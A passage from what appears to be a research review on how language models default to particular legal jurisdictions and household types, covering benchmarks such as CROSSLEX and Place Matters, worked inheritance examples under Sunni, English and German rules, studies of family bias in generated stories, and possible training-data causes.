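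The English answers fit this explanation less well. English courts rarely release anyone from a contract because costs have risen, and they do not normally rewrite the price. If the model were following the law, its English answers should have been closer to the Italian ones. Engel also doesn't establish what a court in any of these countries would do about a price rise of a third, so none of the answers can be marked right or wrong.

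The model may instead have reflected social attitudes. In the World Values Survey, Germans and Britons are more likely than the French and Italians to say that most people can be trusted. Germans also place themselves furthest to the left, followed by Britons, the French and Italians. The model's answers follow the same order, but four countries can be ranked in only 24 ways, so an unrelated statistic would match by chance fairly often.

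The experiment can't separate the two explanations because changing the language changes both the likely law and the likely attitudes. A better design would keep the language fixed and name the country, for example by asking in English about German law and then about Italian law. Engel considered telling the model that it was a judge in a particular country but doubted that it had enough information about the differences between national laws.

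The wording is also a problem because the Italian instructions for the court question, as printed in the appendix, are about whether adjusting the contract would be just and don't mention a court. The Italian result, the most extreme of the four, may therefore be an answer to a different question from the other three. Engel also tested only one story, which he chose because it had given the clearest results in an earlier project. The experiment shows that changing the language can change a model's answer to a legal question, as it did in Wang and Suresh's audit, but not that the model was applying any country's law.

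### One purchase, three legal answers

Naming the jurisdiction removes this ambiguity. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this for China, California and Germany. It covers 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, with seven sets of facts for each issue. These 385 sets of facts produced 6,149 questions.

In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may be valid only if the minor's guardian ratifies it. Under California law, the minor may be able to cancel it. Under German law, the minor's legal representative may have to consent beforehand or approve it afterwards. The Chinese and German conclusions are similar, so a model needs precise knowledge to tell them apart.

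The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Single jurisdiction.** The question names one jurisdiction, and the model chooses the correct conclusion.
- **Joint choice.** Each option lists conclusions for all three jurisdictions, and the model chooses the option in which all three are correct.
- **Matching.** The model receives a pool of conclusions and assigns one to each jurisdiction.

These are the percentages of correct answers for the larger models. In the matching task, an answer counts only if all three assignments are correct.

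| Model | Single jurisdiction | Joint choice | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8 | 86.6 | 30.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can identify plausible legal conclusions but often fail to connect each one to the right legal system. Performance should drop somewhat from the joint task to the matching task, because a model that has learned only one or two of the laws may still rule out every wrong option in the joint task, but matching requires all three.

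### Did two leading models really confuse the jurisdictions?

The sharp drop in GPT-5.6's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on the matching task is suspicious given how Yang and colleagues selected the questions. Three other models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) first answered every candidate question, and Yang and colleagues kept only those on which all three agreed on the answer and cited the expected law. Two legally trained reviewers then checked the remaining questions. This procedure removed questions that such models find hard, so it probably raised the scores on all three tasks. It also means that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had agreed on answers to the same kind of matching question that their direct successors got wrong more than half the time.

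GPT-5.6 usually got a question entirely right or almost entirely wrong. It assigned the right conclusion to China in 47.6% of questions, to California in 46.6% and to Germany in 50.7%. If these errors were independent, it would have got all three right in about 11% of questions (0.476 × 0.466 × 0.507), but it did so in 43.7%.

The published figures can also be used to estimate how many individual assignments a model got right in the questions it failed. For every 100 questions, each with three assignments, GPT-5.6 got about 145 assignments right. The 43.7 fully correct questions account for 131 of these, which leaves 14 correct assignments among the 169 in the failed questions, or 8%. The next table gives the same estimate for other models, along with their citation scores, which measure how well the cited laws match the expected ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

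| Model | Correct assignments in failed questions | Citation score, joint choice | Citation score, matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 8% | 39.3 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 49.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56% | 52.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 57% | 49.8 | 48.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 46.5 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 29.7 | 25.8 |

A model that confuses two legal systems should still get some assignments right, and the last four models did. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got almost none right on the questions they failed. Their citation scores also fell by about half, although a wrong answer does not by itself lower the citation score. Both patterns would appear if the scoring program could not read about half of their responses, perhaps because the format was unexpected. A count of unreadable responses would show whether this happened. Without that count, the scores of 43.7% and 40.5%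 are weak evidence that these models mix up legal systems.

The errors of Claude, Qwen, GLM and Llama look more like real confusion. All four made the most mistakes on China, including Qwen and GLM, which come from Chinese developers and had answered nearly all the single-jurisdiction questions about China correctly. Llama's accuracy on China fell from 94.8% to 42.4%. But the results don't show which jurisdiction's rule a model used instead of the right one, so it is unclear whether these models tend to fall back on American law.

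### Correct conclusions with the wrong sources

Models often cited the wrong provisions even when their conclusions were correct. The citation score combines the share of cited provisions that are correct with the share of expected provisions that the model cited. If the answer key lists one provision and the model cites that one plus an irrelevant one, the score is 67. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all the single-jurisdiction questions correctly but scored only 46.1 on citations. GLM-5.2 had the highest citation score, 67.9.

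These low scores are surprising, since three models had cited the expected law for every question that passed the selection. The final scoring may have been stricter, for example by penalizing additional citations. Still, a citation lets a user check an answer, so a wrong citation makes a correct answer harder to trust.

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was retrieval, which uses a keyword search to find relevant provisions and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval helped models choose the right conclusion in some settings, but it brought only limited gains on a measure that requires both a correct answer and good citations. They point out that a model must still connect each provision it receives to the right jurisdiction.

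The other was fine-tuning, or further training on the benchmark's own questions. This substantially improved small models' citations without reducing their accuracy, and some of them matched or beat much larger commercial models on the combined measure. The gain may not extend to new areas of law. Holding out whole legal issues would test this more strictly, but the researchers only kept together the questions about each set of facts when they divided the data. Each issue has seven sets of facts, so most issues in the test probably appeared in training too, with the same rules and citations.

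Neither remedy addresses questions that don't name a country. The retrieval system starts by identifying the jurisdiction, and every question in the benchmark names at least one.

### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

The accuracy of language models' legal information varies even among large English-speaking cities. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 problems that people had posted on Reddit's legal advice forum and removed clues to the location. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, about each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models had to answer the question, cite a law and summarize it. Two lawyers compared the 900 summaries with the actual laws.

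The lawyers found errors in 45% of the responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Major errors, such as a summary unrelated to the cited provision, were also least common for Los Angeles (24%) and most common for Sydney (46%). About a quarter of Gemini's responses were that no written law applied, and the researchers counted these as free of errors. Excluding all such responses raises the error rates to about 50%, 61% and 68%, but the ranking stays the same.

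The lawyers judged the cited law and its summary, not the advice itself, so these figures don't mean that half of the advice was wrong. In one example, the model correctly gave 21 days as the deadline for a Californian landlord to return a deposit, but the lawyers recorded a minor error because it cited the wrong subsection.

The rates also depended on the area of law. All figures are percentages:

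| Area of law | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and traffic | 41 | 55 | 68 |
| Family | 43 | 55 | 56 |
| Housing | 55 | 61 | 79 |
| Employment | 43 | 48 | 41 |

Employment is the exception, as models did slightly better for Sydney than for Los Angeles. Much Australian employment law is federal, so more people probably write about it online. Errors appeared in 39% of responses that cited the federal Fair Work Act, but in all 32 that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which covers only the state of New South Wales. Curran and colleagues could not inspect the models' training data, but they suggest that models are less accurate on the laws of smaller jurisdictions because those laws appear in the data less often.

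How a jurisdiction organizes its laws may also matter. The responses for Los Angeles cited only 37 different laws, many of them large Californian codes, compared with 78 for London and 62 for Sydney. Citing the right law is easier when one code covers most of a subject. This could help explain Los Angeles's advantage, but not why London did better than Sydney. The choice of problems may also have favoured Los Angeles, since the forum's users are mostly American.

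These errors occurred even though every prompt named the city, so a model that correctly identifies a user's location may still give worse information about some places than others.

### Exams and court decisions in civil-law countries

*TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of knowledge of one civil-law system, Taiwan's. It contains 16,493 multiple-choice questions and 117 essay questions from official exams, along with 14,325 criminal judgments. Of the 13 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the multiple-choice questions, with 81.0%, followed by GPT-5 with 76.7%.

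Five models scored high enough on the essays to pass the lawyers' exam, but none passed the harder exam for judges and prosecutors. The comparison with people is rough because two AI models graded these essays, whereas human examiners had graded the human candidates.

One question about inheritance defeated all 13 models. A widowed parent gives one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other 1.5 million to support his new business. The parent later dies, leaving 3 million in cash. Taiwan's Civil Code treats the gift for the business as an advance on the inheritance, but not the gift for studying. The calculation therefore goes as follows:

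1. Add the business gift to the estate: 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 million.
2. Divide by two: each son's share is 2.25 million.
3. Subtract the advance: the son with the business gets 0.75 million, and the son who studied abroad gets 2.25 million.

Eleven models gave the student 1.5 million, or half the cash. This would be the usual result in many American states, where a gift counts as an advance only if someone recorded it as one in writing. But the models could have divided the cash by two without applying any country's law on gifts, so the error isn't clear evidence of an American default.

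Chen and colleagues translated the 2024 questions into English and gave them to GPT-4o. Its average score hardly changed, but it did better on some laws, such as Taiwan's rules on officials' declarations of property, which draw on American ethics legislation. It did worse on subjects with thresholds specific to Taiwan, such as tax and labour disputes. The researchers attribute the improvement to legal terms that match closely in the two languages. If they are right, asking in English helps where the local law resembles American law and can lower scores elsewhere.

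The models were much worse at citing the law. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked which provisions applied to the facts of a criminal case, 5.7% of its citations were correct and 24.1% referred to provisions that don't exist. A small model trained on Taiwanese text had the best result, 9.9%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to memorization. The comparison included paragraphs and subparagraphs as well as articles, so it may have counted some nearly correct citations as wrong.

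The models trained for Taiwan had mixed results on the multiple-choice questions. Llama-Taiwan-70B scored 63.4%, compared with 60.5% for Llama-3.1-405B, which is almost six times as large. But the two smaller Taiwanese models, Llama-Taiwan-8B (44.9%) and Breeze-7B (39.6%), had the lowest scores of the 13 models, behind the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B (49.7%). Training on local material therefore doesn't reliably make up for a model's other weaknesses.

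Tests built from court decisions carry a different risk, because the decisions can contain the answer. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) asked models to classify decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania, for example by type of court, and the text often included the answer. A keyword search identified the form of a Dutch document correctly 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After Ovcharov hid the words that gave the answer away, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on this task fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, while Claude Sonnet 5's barely changed.

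The *CROSSLEX* scores also call for caution because a formatting problem can look like ignorance of a country's legal system, as it did in Ovcharov's earlier results. The original scoring program marked Czech answers wrong if they contained accents, so models seemed unable to recognize the form of Czech judgments, with scores as low as 0.3%. After the correction, the seven models in the original test scored between 69.8% and 93.1%, and Ovcharov withdrew several findings.

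Ovcharov's benchmark provides little evidence of how well models would advise people in these countries, because identifying a type of document is different from applying the law. It also can't be used to compare civil law with common law, since all five countries have civil-law systems.

### American law in standard tests

Tests built on American law can misrepresent how well a model would serve people elsewhere. In 2023, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues introduced *LEGALBENCH*, a collection of 162 legal tasks in English. They acknowledge that it is skewed towards American law and contracts, which limits what it can show about other jurisdictions.

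These tasks measure skill with American legal material more than a tendency to apply American law when the prompt doesn't call for it, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model assumes American law. In 119 of the 162 tasks, the model interprets a text that the prompt supplies, such as a contract clause. Only five require it to recall a legal rule, and the published example names the American rules of civil procedure. In another task, the model decides whether American sales law or the common law governs a contract, and the prompt explains how to decide.

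MMLU, a widely used test with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, is more likely to reward the default. Its law section includes questions from American bar exams. If a question describes an accident and asks who is liable without naming a country, the answer key follows the American rule, so a model that asks where the accident happened misses a point it would have earned by assuming American law. Translation makes the problem worse, because the American answer still counts as correct in a German version of the question, although a German speaker would probably need the German rule.

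*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much regional knowledge MMLU requires. At least three people reviewed each of 2,850 questions, 50 from every subject. They judged that 28% of the questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Among questions tied to one region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Among questions tied to both Western culture and a single country, 73.9% concerned the United States.

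These percentages apply only to the questions that needed such knowledge. Across the whole sample, roughly one question in eight required knowledge of North America. The audit may have missed some legal assumptions, because its definition of regional knowledge emphasized features such as landmarks and the natural environment. A reviewer who took the American rule for granted might not have noticed that a question depended on it.

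The regional questions can affect which model looks best. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on different parts of the test and compared those rankings with the ranking on the full sample. Rank changes averaged 3.4 per language on questions that needed no regional knowledge and 5.7 on questions that did. The researchers warn that developers who optimize their models for translated versions of MMLU may build the test's cultural assumptions into those models.

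A default could plausibly become stronger that way, but the audit doesn't show that this has happened. A direct test would ask the same law questions with and without the words "under American law". If the scores barely changed, the models must already have been assuming American law. MMLU's section on moral judgments already specifies US moral standards. Adding a similar phrase to the law questions would be an easy improvement.

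Ceron and colleagues reverse the incentive with a test that penalizes answers that use an American framework without saying so. If a query contains a clue to another country, such as a mention of Britain's NHS, the test also requires the response to use that country's framework.

Reporting results by jurisdiction would also help. *There is no free benchmark*, a July 2026 article on legal AI by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, argues that users may need to know the worst results as well as the average. For example, a tenant in Sydney who saw only the overall error rate of 54% in *Place Matters* would not know that every response citing New South Wales tenancy law contained an error.

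### Contracts drafted for another legal system

Defaults can also affect the documents that models write. A model might add a clause about *consideration* to a contract governed by German law. Consideration is something of value given in return for a promise. English law generally requires it for a binding contract, but German law does not. The extra clause may be harmless, but leaving out something that German law requires could cause harm.

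Direct evidence on this is scarce. In *AI-Powered Contracts*, Giampieri asked ChatGPT and Gemini each to write two supply contracts in English, one under the law of England and Wales and one under Italian law. Each chatbot produced identical contracts for the two countries, and some of the drafts were incomplete. This is the clearest example of a model disregarding a legal system that the user had named, but it involves only four contracts from older models. The identical drafts also don't show whether the chatbots followed English law or a generic template that fits neither country well.

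Larger studies of contract drafting have not tested for this problem. In *RCBSF*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a system that revises contracts to reduce legal risks. Their evaluation counts how many known risks the system resolves and grades the text for clarity, rigour, balance and professionalism, but does not specifically check whether clauses suit the contract's governing law. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), which tests how well models write clauses for technology contracts, is not tied to any one jurisdiction and lists this among its limitations.

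A more informative study would have current models draft the same contract under several countries' laws, in each country's language and in English. Local lawyers could mark foreign terms, missing requirements and unenforceable clauses without knowing which model wrote each draft. The English versions would matter because companies in civil-law countries often use English for international contracts, and English alone might lead a model to use common-law terms.

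## Marriage, household and inheritance

Even when it is clear which country's law applies, the right answer to a question about family life can depend on who belongs to the family and how they live. A model can therefore apply the correct law and still give a wrong answer because it assumes the wrong kind of household.

In England, a lone mother can usually consent to her child's planned operation by herself, while a grandmother who has raised a child for years usually needs the parents' authority or a court order. Two married women who conceive through a licensed English clinic are normally both legal parents from birth. German law has traditionally recognised only the woman who gave birth, so her wife has had to adopt the child.

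Budgeting advice often starts from the income of one person or couple. In a joint household, which is common in South Asia, parents and their married children live together and may share income and expenses. Indian tax law treats a Hindu undivided family as a separate taxpayer. In India, unlike in England, parents who can't support themselves can claim maintenance from their adult children.

Marriage takes several legal forms. South Africa recognises customary marriages, including those of a man with several wives, so a form with one box for "spouse" doesn't fit every family there. In England, a couple who had only a religious ceremony may not be legally married.

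Relatives can also matter where the law gives them no formal role. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025), a study with citizens and professionals in Latin America, describes patients who make medical decisions with their families. One participant in Peru said that clinics turn away older people who arrive without an adult child. Telling these patients only to make an appointment with their doctor would be incomplete advice.

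### One estate, three results

Suppose a husband dies without a will or debts and leaves 240,000 to be divided among his wife, son and daughter. The result depends on the system of inheritance:

| System | Wife | Son | Daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunni rules | 30,000 | 140,000 | 70,000 |
| England and Wales | 240,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Germany | 120,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

Under Sunni rules, a widow whose husband left children takes one eighth of the estate, which is 30,000 here. The children share the other 210,000, and each son receives twice as much as each daughter. This assumes that all the heirs are Muslim, that the husband had no other wife and that his parents died before him.

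In England and Wales, the wife receives the first £322,000 and half of anything above it, so she inherits this whole estate. That threshold dates from July 2023, and a higher one would give the same result. If the estate were £500,000, she would receive £411,000 and each child £44,500. She inherits under this rule only if the marriage was legally valid and she outlives her husband by at least 28 days.

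In Germany, the wife inherits a quarter, plus another quarter if the couple had the standard marital property arrangement. The children then split the remaining half equally. If the couple had signed a contract to keep their property separate, each of the three would receive 80,000.

Religion doesn't change the inheritance shares in England or Germany, but it does in India, where Muslims generally inherit under Islamic law and Hindus under a separate statute. A user's stated religion therefore helps a model identify the applicable law in Mumbai but can mislead it in Leeds. A Muslim widow in Leeds who received an answer based on Sunni law might hand over 210,000 that belongs to her. If her husband wanted the Islamic shares, he needed a will. If the couple had only a religious ceremony, she may have no automatic right to any of the estate and would have to ask a court for support from it.

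The English answer would do similar harm elsewhere. A widow in Cairo who believed it might plan to live on money that mostly belongs to her children. A widow in Munich might try to sell the family home without knowing that her children now own half of her husband's share.

If the husband's mother is alive, Sunni rules give her one sixth, or 40,000, which reduces the son's share to about 113,300 and the daughter's to about 56,700. The mother receives nothing under the English or German rules because her son left children. If the husband had two wives, Sunni rules divide the 30,000 between them. An English court would first have to decide whether it recognises the second marriage.

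*Kafala*, a form of guardianship in Islamic law, also affects inheritance differently from adoption, because the child remains the legal child of the birth parents. If the family lives in Germany and the son is in their care under kafala, he inherits nothing automatically, and the widow and daughter receive 120,000 each. If the couple had adopted him as a child, he would receive 60,000. Under Sunni rules, the husband could leave him up to a third of the estate, or 80,000, by will. A model that translates kafala as "adoption" would give this family the wrong answer in either system. Kafala can also mean the sponsorship of migrant workers in the Gulf.

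These examples show the consequences of a wrong assumption, but not how often models make one. The finance experiment gives slight evidence of how often, since mentioning an inheritance did not make models choose Islamic answers more often. *CROSSLEX* includes family law, but its questions always specify the jurisdiction, so it doesn't test which one models assume by default.

### Couples and families in generated stories

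The clearest measurement of a family default concerns couples and comes from Gillespie (2024), *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*. Gillespie asked for a story in which two people fall in love, and for another in which two people want to marry but their parents object. Neither prompt specified the sex of either person. Gillespie ran each prompt 50 times on each of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and two modes of Microsoft's Bing in March and April 2023.

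Only one of the 198 love stories and one of the 200 marriage stories were clearly about a same-sex couple. In 28 of the marriage stories, readers could not tell whether the couple was same-sex. Same-sex couples make up between 1% and 2% of American couples who live together, so a representative set of 398 stories would contain about six. The stories therefore under-represented same-sex couples, but by less than the raw count suggests.

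The marriage stories also had to include a family gathering on a holiday. In 139 of the 154 stories that named the holiday, it was Thanksgiving. Gillespie used a personal account and warns that the tools may have had access to details such as the user's location, which could partly explain the result. All four tools are now obsolete, but the method of leaving out a detail and repeating the request many times is still good.

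Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) addressed a different question in *StereoTales*, a much larger study of newer models. They collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt specified one characteristic of the main character, such as politics or income. Other models then recorded 19 characteristics from each story, including marital status and whether the character had children.

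The researchers looked for characteristics that appeared at least twice as often in one group as in the stories overall. Progressive characters, for example, were disproportionately single in 18 of the 23 models, and characters in cities were disproportionately childless in five.

This method can't detect a default that applies to everyone. If every character were married with two children, no group would stand out. But Le Jeune and colleagues released the stories, so other researchers could count how often the main character is married or a parent, and check who else lives in the home.

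A character's name alone may change the family that a model invents. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to complete 96 stories about characters with South African names. The models usually made fathers stoic and mothers emotional. In stories about Black male characters, the father was frequently dead or missing.

The researchers describe the study as exploratory and give no counts. Many South African children live apart from their fathers, so even a count would mean little without household statistics for comparison. The stories also seem to present a father's absence as a loss, but a father who works in another city may still support his family.

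Other work on generated text does not measure what household models assume by default. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) and *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) study children's stories, but their prompts already specify the parent's or narrator's role in the family. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models used answers to a personality test to invent people, whose average age was about 30 and who lived mostly in large American cities. In a similar study, researchers could ask models who each invented person lives with.

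### Parenting time in a Czech divorce

In *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), Harašta, Vašina and colleagues tested how models divide children's time between divorcing parents. The prompt described a couple with children and told the model to apply Czech law, which does not distinguish between mothers and fathers. One parent had a serious problem, such as heavy drinking or violence. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent 1 and Parent 2 in the other.

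The neutral version matters because Eve and Parent 2 had taken parental leave and earned less, which could justify a different division of time. The table gives the average percentage of time the parent with the problem received. The last column estimates the effect of the names, in percentage points, by subtracting the gap between Parent 1 and Parent 2 from the gap between Adam and Eve.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Effect of the names |
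|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 0 |

Harašta and colleagues conclude that all four models favoured Eve and always gave her more time than the neutral baseline, but Llama gave her slightly less than the baseline's Parent 2. Llama's preference for Eve over Adam matches its preference for Parent 2 over Parent 1, so the names seem to have made no difference.

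Claude's large effect also needs checking. It gave a mother who repeatedly hurt her children 67% of their time on average, compared with 8% for a father and 3% for either neutral parent. A mother who was violent towards her partner received 68%, compared with 30% for Parent 2. A preference for mothers could produce these figures, but so could a recording error that gave Eve the other parent's share. Reading the original answers would show which explanation is correct.

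The results are preliminary, with no tests of statistical significance, and 13% of the responses contained no usable division of time. Czech courts also still favour mothers in practice, awarding them sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. The responses might therefore be predictions of a court's decision rather than reflect the models' own preferences. The experiment measures only how models treat mothers and fathers, because the prompt had already established that there were two parents.

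### Marriage and caste in South Asia

Two studies of South Asian families also specify details that a test of defaults would leave out. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (Rinki, Raj and colleagues, 2025) prompted one open model, mT0-xxl, in ten South Asian languages for stories, to-do lists, and descriptions of hobbies and values. The prompts gave each person's religion, sex, marital status and number of children, in 48 combinations, and the model produced 100,800 responses.

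The researchers translated the responses into English and searched them for 923 words that reflect local expectations about marriage, gender and religion. They gave more weight to words that were common in the texts about one group and rare elsewhere. Stories linked married Hindu men with "love" and "happy", single men with "lonely", and divorced and widowed women with "lose". To-do lists for women featured words such as "clean", "chore" and "housewife".

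The to-do lists are the most relevant to practical advice because they assign housework. But counting words doesn't show whether a story endorses or criticises an expectation, and mT0-xxl is an old model. If the prompts left out marital status and children, researchers could test for defaults by checking whether the lists included a husband or a school run.

The other study, *Sima Alunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026), concerns caste, the hereditary hierarchy that still influences many Indian marriages. It took real profiles from an Indian matchmaking site and varied the caste and income. Models from five families, including GPT, Gemini and Llama, then rated each match from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a stated caste. Average ratings were up to about 30% higher for matches within a caste than for matches between castes. Ratings fell as the distance between castes grew, with a further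 reduction for Dalits, the group at the bottom of the hierarchy.

One of the three ratings was for social acceptance, and a low score there for a cross-caste match may be an accurate prediction. Only about 5% of Indian marriages crossed caste lines in a 2012 survey. But a matchmaking service could treat such a prediction as a recommendation and make these marriages even rarer. Researchers could test whether models assume that caste matters by leaving it out of the profiles and seeing which models bring it up.

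### Advice about children and ageing parents

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a test of children's safety, comes closest to checking whether advice assumes a two-parent household. Under its special grading rules for China, where grandparents are often a child's main carers, answers lose credit if they name only parents as trusted adults. The same rules penalise advice that assumes the use of Instagram or a public confrontation with a bully, so an overall score would not isolate the family assumption.

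Advice for carers can assume that they have money, as well as a particular type of family. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) describes a woman with a household income of $35,000 who looks after her mother. A chatbot suggests hiring a temporary replacement carer at $30 an hour. Ten hours a week would cost $15,600 a year, or 45% of her household's income. Madad, who works for a company that makes a care app, also warns that the advice "you need to set boundaries" may treat close family ties as a disorder. These examples illustrate errors the test looks for, but they don't show how common those errors are.

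Existing studies contain some of the material needed for a better test. *CultureConverse* (2026) simulates conversations in East and Southeast Asia and has a category for duties to parents, including money and living arrangements. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) includes the dilemma of an eldest child with a job offer abroad and parents who need support. That prompt describes the family's expectations in detail, so it tests which values a model favours. To test defaults, researchers would describe only the job offer and check whether the answer mentions parents.

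### A direct test

No published study appears to have directly measured what kind of household language models assume when they give practical advice. There seem to be no tests at all of the households they assume in budgets or official forms. It is plausible that models default to the two-parent household, but the available evidence doesn't establish it.

A direct test would use pairs of requests that differ only in whether they describe the household. Both versions would name the same place, so that a change in the answer could not come from a different guess about the country. Two pairs might look like this:

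| | Budget | Medical consent |
|---|---|---|
| Household unstated | "I live in Pune and earn 60,000 rupees a month. Help me plan a budget." | "A seven-year-old girl in England needs an operation next month. Who has to sign the consent form?" |
| Household stated | The same, plus "I live with my parents, my brother and his wife, and we pool our incomes." | The same, plus "I'm her grandmother. She lives with me, and her parents work abroad." |
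| What the answer might assume | A person living alone, a couple, a couple with children, or a joint household | That the user is a parent, that two parents live with the child, or that someone else is raising her |
| What makes it usable for this family | It plans for pooled income and shared costs, or asks about them | It explains who has legal authority and how the grandmother can obtain the parents' consent |

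Coders would first record the household that each answer assumes, with separate codes for answers that cover several households, contain a question or assume no particular household. People who live in the kind of household described would then judge whether they could use the answer to the prompt that describes it and the answer to the prompt that doesn't. They would judge the second answer by the same family's needs, because those needs are the same whether or not the user mentions them. Local lawyers would check the legal points.

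Two figures would summarise the results:

- Default share = answers that assume a particular household ÷ all answers to the unstated requests
- Usability gap = share of usable answers with the household stated − share with it unstated

Suppose 90% of answers are usable for joint families when the request describes the household and 30% when it doesn't. The gap would show that the model can advise these families but often gives answers that don't suit them unless the request describes the household. If only 35% were usable even with the description, the main problem would be a lack of knowledge. The test would need many different requests, each run several times.

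### Guessing the commonest household

For some requests, a model can sensibly assume the most common local household, as a stranger would. A parent who asks for a bedtime story and gets one about the wrong kind of family can ask for another.

The most common type of household depends on who the question is about. In the United States, married couples with children under 18 make up less than a fifth of households, and people who live alone outnumber them. But about seven in ten children live with two parents. So a model could reasonably assume a two-parent household when asked about a child's homework, but not when asked about rent.

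A model that assumes the most common type of household can still be wrong for many users. Sharmin and Ratna (2026), in *Beyond Judgment*, surveyed 107 pregnant women and mothers about using chatbots for support. Of these, 67 lived in nuclear families, 31 in joint families, and nine apart from their husbands, so assuming a nuclear family would be wrong for 40 of them, or 37%. Sharmin and Ratna recruited through Facebook, so these shares don't describe any country's population. Mothers in joint families were especially likely to value chatbots as a way to avoid relatives' judgment, which suggests that people outside the most common type of household may have particular reasons to ask a chatbot.

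Whether a model should guess also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If answering one question takes the user 1 unit of effort, and a guess is right 63% of the time, guessing is better only when the harm from a wrong answer is equivalent to less than 1 ÷ 0.37, or about 2.7, units of effort. A poor bedtime story probably falls below that threshold, but an inheritance answer that leads a widow to give away 210,000 does not.

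## Training data, tuning and processing inside the model

A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which produces a base model. Tuning then teaches it to follow requests and act as an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people or other models rate higher. The company that runs the model may also add instructions that users can't see.

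A default could come from any of these steps. Wang and Suresh suggest several possible causes of the defaults in their audit but say that it can't separate them. Elbadry and colleagues propose another, that models favour the framework they know better. Each cause makes a different prediction:

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| English training text is mostly about American institutions | Base models already have the default, and different text would change it |
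| American raters reward American answers during tuning | The default grows during tuning, and raters from elsewhere would produce a different one |
| The model knows one framework better | Teaching it another framework makes it choose that one more often |
| The provider adds hidden instructions | The default disappears when researchers run the model on their own computers |

Wang and Suresh ran three of their seven models themselves, so no provider could add instructions. The default in all three still depended on the language of the prompt. Across the three conditions, Llama-3.1-8B used a US framework for 49% of English prompts and 2% of Chinese ones. The pattern can therefore occur without hidden instructions. A provider's software can still change the default in a particular product, as Chen and Koudas showed when Gemini answered for the country where the network was located.

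### American text and missing labels

If "income tax" usually appears near the names of American agencies in the training text, a model will learn to answer an English question about income tax with American rules. Chinese terms may lead to mainland Chinese rules in the same way. Wang and Suresh note that only about 8% of the text used to train Llama 3 was in languages other than English, not counting code and mathematics. But English text also comes from Britain, India and Australia, so this figure doesn't show how much of the English text describes American institutions.

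In *DiSCo* (2026), six models chose among options from twelve cultures without any information about the user. They picked the British or American option about 35% of the time, twice the share expected from an even split. *DiSCo* attributes this pattern to imbalanced training data because models from different developers share it. But all six models had been tuned, so similar tuning could also explain it.

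*MAPLE* trained models from scratch on English news articles. One version's training data included labels giving each article's web address, country and continent, and the other's had the same articles without labels. The test paired questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" with two countries in turn, and measured how often the model's preferences moved towards the right answer for both.

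The labels raised this rate from 6.0% to 7.8% in models with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and from 21.4% to 24.1% in models with three billion. The versions with and without labels were trained on the same articles and given the country's name with each question, so the labels caused the improvement. Ordinary training text may leave a model with facts about many countries but too little information about which country each fact applies to.

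The effect is small compared with the effect of model size, which more than tripled the rate. The experiment also doesn't show that American text causes an American default, because both versions were trained on the same amount of it.

Nguyen and Ahmad found that extra training on Arabic text did not move AceGPT-7B towards Arab values, which may be a counterexample to the claim that training text determines a model's values. They suspect that the apparent Western bias in such studies comes partly from the survey used to measure it. However, this result comes from only one small model, and the standard scoring could not place its answers on the map of values. Extra training may also be too weak to displace what a model learned first, and a model's answers about values may not follow the same pattern as its answers about tax law.

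### Before and after tuning

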